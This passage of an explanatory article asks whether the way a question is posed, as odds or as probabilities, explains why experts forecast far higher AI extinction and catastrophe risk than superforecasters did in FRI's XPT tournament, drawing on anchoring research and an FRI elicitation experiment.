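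As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Research by Welsh, at the University of Adelaide, supports this. He tested 62 people and found that numbers they had seen earlier had less influence on the estimates of those with more expertise. That kind of expertise may not reduce the effect here, because nobody has experience of how often humanity goes extinct.

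A smaller effect could still be enormous, but it would explain the gap only if it differed between the two groups. If asking for odds lowered everyone's forecasts of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000, the experts' figure would fall from 3% to 1 in 20 million and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 1 in 160 million. The experts' figure would still be eight times as high. But the reader who blamed the format imagined a case in which odds lower superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' figure would then be about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' about 1 in 330,000, and the gap would be gone.

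The gap in the XPT may partly reflect a difference in how the two groups use small probabilities. The experts' median for nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but for nuclear extinction, which both groups thought much less likely, it was seven times as high. The ratio for AI catastrophe was also largest for 2030, the date with the lowest forecasts. This pattern would appear if experts rarely gave probabilities below 0.1%, but also if they disagreed with superforecasters about several steps on the way to a disaster, because those disagreements multiply.

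The format is a weaker explanation for the gap between forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100. People use both 12% and 2% in everyday life, and the two would justify very different decisions. The same is true of the 5% and 1% on the nuclear panel.

Karger described a large FRI experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that tests different ways of asking about low and medium probabilities. Researchers can score such forecasts if they ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. After a few hundred people had answered, some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether this would hold up. FRI does not appear to have published the results. A method that improves forecasts of lightning deaths might not improve forecasts of extinction, which has no known frequency.
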